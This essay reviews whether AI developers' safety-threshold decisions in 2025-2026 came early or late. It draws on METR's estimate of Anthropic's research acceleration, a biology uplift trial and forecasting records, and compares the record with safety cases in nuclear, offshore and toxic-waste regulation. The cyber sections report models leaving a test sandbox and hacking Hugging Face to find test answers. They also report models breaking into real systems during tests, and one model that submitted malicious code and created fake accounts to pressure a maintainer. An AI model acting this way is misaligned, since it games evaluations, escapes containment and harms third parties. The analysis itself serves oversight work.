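On 8 July, Anthropic reworded the threshold so that a doubled pace of progress could meet it without full automation. The change partly addresses METR's objection, whether or not METR prompted it. It also quantifies a standard previously worded as "dramatically accelerate".

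A doubling in the pace of overall progress is a late sign of automation, though, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from better methods as well as from more training compute. If AI speeds up only the search for better methods, that search has to run perhaps two and a half to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra works at METR, but she wrote in a personal capacity and had no part in its study of Anthropic.

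Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, finding better methods three times as fast takes nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour must speed up four to nine times. She raises this to about ten because ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally reported gains of about twelvefold.

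On the same assumptions, and before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, AI that doubled researchers' output would raise the overall pace by only 20 to 30 percent. The median gain in the February survey was about a doubling. If the survey was accurate, AI could already have been making a large difference to daily work while Anthropic's rough measure of progress showed almost no change. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, so the real effect may have been smaller. Either way, a company that watches only the overall pace will notice automation well after its researchers do.

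The August report was the first to apply the new wording. Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company merged into production. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

Anthropic's published estimates then rose quickly, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In late September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The documentation for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, and the estimate reached about 1.9 when METR included recent internal models. Mowshowitz argues that someone who saw only the public models could have concluded that progress jumped once, with Claude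 Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Outsiders were therefore late, however good their analysis, because the models that showed the trend most clearly were not public.

### METR's estimate and Anthropic's announcement

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

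That interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The scores also cover only well-specified tasks, so progress on work that is harder to grade may have been slower.

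The figure of 1.9 is an average over a whole year, and the pace at the end of that year may have been higher. The final rate would be 2.8 if the pace had climbed steadily from the old rate, or 1.9 if it had jumped at the start and then stayed level. Either way, METR dates the start of the faster period to about four months before Anthropic described its progress as relatively steady.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a speed-up from AI alone of about 1.7 times, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. Less than three months earlier, in the previous forecast from their group, the AI Futures Project, even the most aggressive forecaster had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Good forecasts could in principle make up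 for slow tests, but these forecasters expected the speed-up later than it came.

The 80 percent figure is open to dispute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it. In the model he uses, doubling software progress takes about three and a half times as much labour if experimental compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if that compute also doubles. He concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. The disagreement is partly about what to count as AI's contribution, since on his argument the extra compute is itself a response to AI. It still matters because the threshold requires that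 automated research plausibly account for much of the doubling.

Readers can't settle the matter from the published evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing better research methods could help others reach dangerous capabilities sooner. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

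METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models. One member of its team had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny notes that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. That check could have provided independent evidence of how much effort was going into readiness.

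METR published its review of the August risk report on the same day as its estimate. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

That is less damaging to Anthropic than it may sound. In August, the company denied only that research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. On METR's figures, AI was still speeding up research by a factor of about 1.7 in the autumn, so the denial was probably accurate. An early-warning threshold is also supposed to trigger while the risk is low. METR reported that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

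However, the threshold also counts a doubling that the company expects, and the trend was upward. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. In early November, according to Cotra, Anthropic warned in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thought it already had. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

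If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic's declaration came at least 118 days late, enough to use up almost all of a twofold margin at a four-month doubling time. If only future models will cross it, the declaration was early. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes rates above and below the required doubling, so even eleven weeks of inside access did not settle which is true. Anthropic might have had to act in July if its rule had required it to rule out a doubling, but could still be waiting if the rule had required proof of one.

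## Were past threshold decisions early or late?

A developer that turns on safeguards because a model might be dangerous is making a forecast that later evidence can support or undermine. But a precaution can prove unnecessary without having been a mistake. If a company adds safeguards when it sees a one in ten chance that a model has crossed a threshold, they will turn out to be unneeded nine times in ten. Whether they were worth having depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do without them. Developers have rarely published such odds, so outsiders can compare their decisions with what happened later but can't properly score them.

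### Two precautionary ratings in biology

Anthropic began preparing its stricter protections before it had a model that needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, then its newest model, did not require them, but the company thought its next models might. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections on as a precaution, but released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under its ordinary level 2 standard.

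OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the launch as High in biology and chemistry. A model meets the High threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this. In August OpenAI rated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way, in nearly the same words. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the ChatGPT agent rating as a practice for other developers to copy.

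In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median of 421 respondents gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating in this area to High that year, which it did. Most respondents were junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that they underestimated how much models could help non-experts. But that conclusion relies on OpenAI's own rating, and OpenAI had called the first such rating precautionary. The respondents may have been right about the models but not expected OpenAI to be so cautious.

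### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct later evidence. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, let 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Opus 4, and the safety classifiers were off.

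Over eight weeks, the participants tried to teach themselves skills involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a common laboratory virus. Nobody gave them a procedure or told them which materials to choose.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The two groups didn't differ significantly on any single task either.

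This result surprised nearly everyone who had tried to predict it. Before the results were out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast of the share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
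|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although they knew the work best. Even the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate. On this evidence, Opus 4 probably did not turn ordinary novices into competent virus builders, and the level 3 protections came before the danger they were meant to address.

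### Why the trial does not settle the matter

The trial was too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. Fewer did, so they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from roughly 7 percent to 12 percent. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

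The AI group also showed signs of partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached the step. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 percent of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, while the novice in Karnofsky's example has six months. With more time, more of the AI group might have finished the work, or people might have kept failing at the same steps.

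Success in the trial was in some ways easier than it would be for a real attacker, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to combine. It was harder in other ways, since two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, and participants in both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model. A developer has to worry about the most resourceful users, whose results an average can hide, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case.

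They also recruited only people with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. AI may well make people with some training dangerous first, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The evidence about such people comes from written exercises. In Anthropic's 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview, which had 33 participants, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it when planning a catastrophic scenario, although none of the plans was fully workable. The trial used a later model and tested only written plans, so it is weak evidence about Opus 4.

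The null result mildly reassured respondents to the forecasting survey. When Parry and colleagues asked 65 of them again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

None of this was available when the companies had to decide. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic's decision, and by then the models they had tested were out of date. A developer that waited for a laboratory trial before acting would be relying on results from a model it had already replaced.

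### Later ratings in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biological threshold, which covers non-novel weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

If some model between Opus 4 and Opus 5.5 was the first to cross the lower threshold, Anthropic's protections were at most sixteen months early. For eleven of those months, Anthropic unknowingly left its contractors' traffic unfiltered. Starting early gave the company time to find this fault, possibly before the capability was clearly there. If it had waited for proof of danger before switching on the same filters, it would have had the same fault after the danger was proven.

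These later ratings are also judgements by the developer, so they can't confirm the earlier ones. A repeat of the laboratory trial with current models would be better evidence. After seeing the first result, the median survey respondent expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. If 25 percent succeeded in a 2026 repeat, the 2025 precaution would look well timed, since the filters would have been running before models had the abilities.

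### What came before the Hugging Face breach

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* announced that the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. A High model can develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully assist a complex, covert intrusion. The company had reason to hurry because its models' scores on competition-style hacking exercises had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November.

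Outside forecasters were slower to see this. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected the best model to score 62 percent on Cybench, a set of professional hacking competition tasks, but it scored 82 percent. Epoch AI attributes the gap partly to respondents not extending existing trends, and partly to their belief that developers would be reluctant to report high scores.

ExploitGym, a harder test that appeared on 11 May 2026, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known weakness in real software into a working attack. According to the results quoted in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54, and every other model tested on fewer than 15. The best score was only about 17 percent, so a reader could have taken the results as reassurance or as a warning.

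Two months later, OpenAI was running this test on GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model, which were set to refuse less than usual. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* gives the dates. On 11 July the models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face shut them out two days later. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that the intruders were its own models.

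Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to carry out the hack should not have surprised anyone. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network. The security company Irregular had watched Sol find unknown flaws in widely used software. AISI had also described a model that, when mistakenly given an impossible task, tried to get into the systems running the test.

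Epoch AI wrote this the day after OpenAI's admission, when it was easy to pick out the right warnings. Mythos and Sol also scored far above the earlier trend on Epoch's own index of hacking ability, so a careful forecaster following that trend would have expected the ability later than it came. Still, the test results existed before the breach, and OpenAI had been planning for High models for seven months.

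The High threshold therefore gave timely warning of what models could do. It did not protect Hugging Face, because High safeguards are required only once a model is released, and staff had deliberately weakened them for this internal test.

### Was the Critical rating late?

The timing is harder to defend for OpenAI's next level, Critical. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. The first is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, for which Astra later received the rating. The second is the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

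In July the models used at least three unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and nobody had asked them to attack anyone. That comes close to the second description, although Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target, and the unreleased model may have done the parts that Sol could not. On 7 August OpenAI still described Sol as High and not Critical, but did not address whether the breach was relevant to that rating.

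The same announcement covered Astra, which had no part in the breach. OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It announced tighter security and monitoring at once, and confirmed the rating in its own assessment on 1 September, 25 days later. OpenAI acted before release but after the ability existed inside the company, so the rating was early for the public and late by some unknown amount for OpenAI's own systems.

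Other developers had similar problems. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Meta and Google confirmed that some of their models had also entered companies' systems during tests. In a July test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

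These cases make it unlikely that the breach was an isolated event at one careless company. They also show a weakness in relying on tests to warn of dangerous abilities, because testing an ability like this one can be its first dangerous use. The companies' responses, which included pausing some training, came afterward.

### How forecasts of capability have scored

Many more people have forecast AI progress than have made threshold decisions, and their forecasts are easier to score. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. What they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

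| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
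| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

These misses are correlated. AI progress sped up in 2024, and anyone who expected it to return to the older, slower trend would have been late on most of the questions at once. Todd names this expectation as a main cause of his own errors, and writes that he corrected for it by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. If others have done the same, a further correction now could overshoot.

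The group of forecasters matters too. Respondents to the 2025 survey, who mostly expected rapid progress, were almost exactly right about FrontierMath (forecast 40 percent, actual 40.7) and a test of machine learning research (forecast 1.1, actual 1.13). They were too optimistic about a well-known software engineering test. Their largest miss on a benchmark was in hacking, one of the few areas where a miss bears directly on a threshold.

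For laboratory work, the error was in the opposite direction. People underestimated how well models would do on tests, but overestimated how well novices would do with help from models. Todd reports something similar for the economy, where most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. Higher test scores carry over more directly to hacking, which requires no physical work.

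A median forecast is the date by which the forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. A developer that aims to have its protections ready on that date accepts an even chance of being late, even if the forecast is accurate, and a worse chance if forecasters tend to underestimate progress. The company in the first section expects to reach the biological threshold in 24 months and needs 18 months to build adequate security. If 24 months is its median forecast and it starts in month 6, it has an even chance of being late. If it also sees a one-in-ten chance that the capability arrives within 12 months, it would need to have started six months ago to have a 90% chance of being ready in time.

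Forecasts that sounded extreme have been closer to what happened. AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress, was among the most accurate forecasts that Todd looked at. Events moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described, so a development it placed a year away would have taken 13 to 17 months. A developer that planned around it in 2025 would have been a little early on most things.

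### The harm that safeguards hide

An uneventful year after a precautionary rating can't show whether the safeguards worked or were never needed, because nothing would have happened in either case.

Even without safeguards, it would take a long time to learn much about the risk of a rare disaster. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The chance of going 18 months without such an epidemic is about 99.5 percent at the lower risk and about 98 percent at the higher one. A quiet year and a half is therefore almost no evidence that the companies overreacted.

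Researchers can learn more by removing the safeguards under controlled conditions, as Hong and colleagues did. Models with published weights offer a rougher check, because anyone can remove their safeguards. In *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (Axios, 2026), experts said such models were only months from being able to repeat the breach. Epoch AI was less sure of the timing. One leading Chinese model was four to seven months behind Anthropic's in hacking ability, but Mythos and Sol had broken the trend that would be used to estimate the delay.

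If attacks rise sharply once those models catch up, the restrictions on Mythos and Sol were probably preventing harm. The restrictions may have worked even if attacks don't rise, because defenders have been using the restricted models to find and fix flaws in the meantime.

| Decision | Date | Stated confidence | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections | May 2025 | Could not make a good case that the risk was low | No significant help to novices in the laboratory trial, which included Opus 4 but was small | Unknown, leaning early |
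| OpenAI rates ChatGPT agent High in biology | July 2025 | No "definitive evidence" | The same trial, which used other OpenAI models | Unknown, leaning early |
| OpenAI plans as though each new model could be High in cybersecurity | December 2025 | A possibility, with no probability given | Strong test results in May 2026 and the Hugging Face breach in July | Early, by no more than seven months |
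| OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical | Restated August 2026 | No probability given | Sol took part in a breach that used at least three unknown flaws | Unknown, possibly late |
| OpenAI treats Astra as possibly Critical | 7 August 2026 | "Cannot rule out" | OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September | Early for release, late for internal use |
| Anthropic declares its automated-research threshold met | 10 November 2026 | Based on what it expects of future models | METR finds it plausible that the July models had crossed it | Unknown |
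| Anthropic judges Claude Mythos 5.2 below its higher biological threshold | November 2026 | No probability given | None yet | Unknown |

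## What have older industries learned about caution in safety cases?

Catastrophes at nuclear plants and on oil platforms are too rare for anyone to judge a safeguard by waiting to see whether it fails. British operators of such systems must instead make a safety case in advance, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). By the time AI researchers began adapting it in earnest in 2024, engineers and regulators had argued for decades about how much pessimism such an analysis should include, and where.

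### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose an oil company claims that a gas fire on its platform will not reach the sleeping quarters. Its evidence is a furnace test in which the dividing wall held for two hours. For the test to support the claim, the company also has to argue that a real fire would burn no hotter than the furnace, that valves would cut off the gas within two hours, and that nobody has since drilled through the wall to run a cable. Each argument needs its own evidence, and a critic can challenge any of them.

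Engineers first have to decide what a safety case covers by drawing a boundary around the system (Long, 2026, *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*). The boundary should include the risks the designer is responsible for without making the designer answer for things it can't control. Engineers also specify the conditions in which the system will operate, and usually consider its intended use, not deliberate abuse.

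The burden of proof falls on the organisation that wants to run the system, so a regulator can reject a weak case without proving that the system is dangerous. Demanding proof of harmlessness would forbid every option, including inaction, because inaction creates risks too. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejects the strongest form of precaution for this reason. A safety case only needs to show that the risk is acceptable, but somebody has to decide what is acceptable.

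### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, restarted a pump without knowing that the previous shift had removed its safety valve. The resulting leak caused explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case for each installation. He also recommended taking safety regulation away from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made safety cases compulsory, so operators had to look for hazards themselves instead of mainly following detailed rules.

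RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft helped to coordinate the rescue at Piper Alpha, as Haddon-Cave (2013) mentions in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech about the loss of one of them. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, traced the danger to design decisions made decades earlier.

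The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how it went wrong. The Ministry of Defence left the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods took no part, and very few of them knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The safety case left 40 percent of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one, and did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel ran close to very hot pipes.

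Those involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the conclusion as known and wrote an argument to fit it. More pessimistic numbers would not have helped, because a wider margin on the risks they had analysed could not make up for a risk they had failed to deal with.

Lord Cullen heard similar complaints at a later inquiry, into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told him that auditors checked paperwork when they should have checked what was actually happening. An audit of paperwork would also have missed a lapse at Anthropic, which left its biological weapons filters off for contractors for eleven months. The company's procedures listed the filters as active, but an auditor who sent a forbidden question from a contractor's account would have found that they were off.

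Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He wanted them to be short, written in-house with the people who operate the equipment, and renamed "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. Two York academics whom Haddon-Cave cites proposed a change that needs no new name: a case should argue that "the risks are controlled", rather than that the system is safe, and should list where more work is needed.

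### How British law weighs caution against cost

British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call the result ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained in 1949, in a case about a death in a coal mine, that an employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. Since 1974, an employer on trial has had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

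The Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, also sets outer limits. It normally treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable if it is above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

In a hypothetical example, a platform with a crew of 100 faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a fire that would kill everyone. A stronger wall would halve that chance for 20 years, saving an average of 100 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.1 lives. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the wall's benefit is £200,000. If a cost counts as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the company must build the wall unless it costs more than £2 million.

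The caution in this calculation comes from the factor of ten. The company can use its honest estimate of the chance of fire, and a critic who thinks ten is too low can say so without disputing the engineering.

Feakins and colleagues recommend that AI developers also reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They acknowledge that even a negligible chance of human extinction would make the severity appear infinite, but suggest that ALARP eases the problem because a developer may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate. However, no amount of spending is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so ALARP can limit spending only after somebody has put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a level of risk that society will accept. AI developers have generally done neither.

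### From pessimistic inputs to realistic estimates

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down because fission products keep decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to get water to the fuel before its metal cladding fails. Engineers can't test this by breaking a pipe in a working power station, so they have to calculate what would happen. At the start of the 1970s, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that the emergency water might escape through the break before it reached the core.

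After long public hearings, the US Atomic Energy Commission issued a rule in 1974 that limited the calculated temperature of the cladding to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), along with other measures of damage. The rule's Appendix K required pessimistic assumptions throughout the calculation.

| Part of the calculation | What Appendix K required |
|---|---|
| Reactor power before the break | At least 2 percent above the licensed level |
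| Heat from radioactive decay | 20 percent above the values in a proposed 1971 standard |
| Heat from hot cladding reacting with steam | An equation that later research found to overstate it |
| Emergency water injected early in the accident | In the commonest type of reactor, counted as lost |
| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure has happened |

The first two assumptions together raise the decay heat by about 22 percent, since 1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224. The other assumptions raise the temperature further.

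This was a sensible way to regulate something that nobody could yet predict well. Each assumption covered a gap in knowledge without the companies having to agree on how large the gap was. But an operator could not tell from a calculated temperature of 2,100°F what would probably happen in an accident, or how likely the cladding was to get that hot.

The rule also encouraged engineers to concentrate on the sudden rupture of the largest pipes. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a valve that stuck open, which amounted to a small leak, and investigators criticised the industry and its regulator for neglecting such accidents.

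Meanwhile, researchers in several countries ran large experiments. At the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho, researchers there repeatedly drained the coolant from a small reactor with real nuclear fuel. The fuel stayed much cooler than Appendix K methods predicted. In September 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation, amended the rule. A company could now calculate the temperature realistically if it also estimated the uncertainty and showed a "high level of probability" that the limits would not be exceeded. Guidance the next year accepted a probability of 95 percent.

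One method that engineers later adopted applies caution once, to the final result. They run the calculation 59 times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from its plausible range. If T is the temperature that 95 percent of possible outcomes stay below, the chance that all 59 runs stay below T is 0.95^59, or about 5 percent. Engineers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the hottest run is at least as hot as T. If that run is below 2,200°F, they have met the standard.

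Regulators could accept the change because they had experiments to check the realistic calculations against, they kept the 2,200°F limit, and companies could go on using Appendix K. The old assumptions were also restricting how some plants could run, which raised the cost of electricity for little gain in safety. The change removed some hidden margin, but it let regulators learn roughly how much margin they had.

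### Compounded caution in toxic-waste assessment

American agencies took longer to move away from pessimistic inputs in their estimates of cancer risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser's *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) examined how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated this risk for pollutants, including hazardous waste. Assessors typically assumed that a waste site lay near drinking-water wells and in soil that let chemicals through easily, and they did not allow for people discovering the contamination and switching to other water. For air pollution, they estimated the highest individual risk by assuming that somebody spent a whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

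Each assumption may be defensible alone, but the exaggerations multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles the expected value of each, the estimate is 32 times too high. For a dry-cleaning fluid, two plausible values for each of only three factors gave estimates that differed by a factor of up to 35,000, and the usual procedure would have produced the highest one.

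Nichols and Zeckhauser were more worried about uneven exaggeration than about high estimates. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. B will then look two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator that restricts B first, or lets A replace B, will make people less safe while believing it has been careful.

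Something like this nearly happened with petrol. In 1985 the EPA planned a sharp cut in lead, which it estimated would protect 150,000 children from potentially hazardous levels of lead in their blood and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. Critics warned that refiners might replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated the benzene risk from workers who breathed more than a thousand times as much of it as the public did, assuming that the risk fell only in proportion to the dose. For lead, by contrast, it counted only effects that studies had found at or near current levels, and its estimate of deaths left out women, non-white men, and men younger than 40 or older than 59. The cut went ahead because even the inflated benzene estimate was small and further analysis suggested that benzene emissions would probably fall.

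The economists James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi later recalculated the risks at sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up abandoned toxic waste. When they replaced several of the EPA's cautious values with averages, the estimated risk at many sites fell low enough that cleanup would have been optional. In 1997 the EPA issued a policy accepting probabilistic analysis, in which assessors use a range of values for each input, much as nuclear engineers had been doing.

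In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency disputes the view in Congress that risk experts are overcautious. The lead estimate supports the director's position, since the EPA left most adults out of its count of deaths. An agency can overstate some parts of a risk and miss others entirely. With a fixed cautious assumption, regulators also don't have to argue about every number in every case, and companies that find the assumption too strict have a reason to pay for better evidence.

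Nichols and Zeckhauser would base decisions on the expected value, the average of the possible risks weighted by probability. If scientists think there is a 90 percent chance that a chemical causes 1 cancer per 100,000 people and a 10 percent chance that it causes 10, the expected value is 1.9. That is about a fifth of the cautious estimate but nearly twice the most likely one, because it includes the worse possibility. A society that especially fears cancer can then spend more to prevent each case. Where nobody can calculate the probabilities, Nichols and Zeckhauser would ask several experts for their estimates, though they admit that this is a long-run goal.

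The warning about exaggerating some risks more than others applies to AI frameworks. Developers have been cautious about biology, where tests probably overstate the danger from novices, yet OpenAI left a model unmonitored in cybersecurity, where tests understate the danger. A developer that is cautious about one danger may look careful overall while giving too little attention to another.

### Safety cases for AI

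*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Early cases mostly relied on the model's inability to do serious harm, even if somebody wanted it to. Researchers at AISI wrote a template for such a case about cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that part of the template offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two. The missing argument would have to show that the tests cover the ways an attacker might use the model, and that the testers gave it enough tools and computing time.

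Inability cases also expire once a model can do the dangerous thing, which leaves its developer to argue from safeguards, monitoring or alignment.

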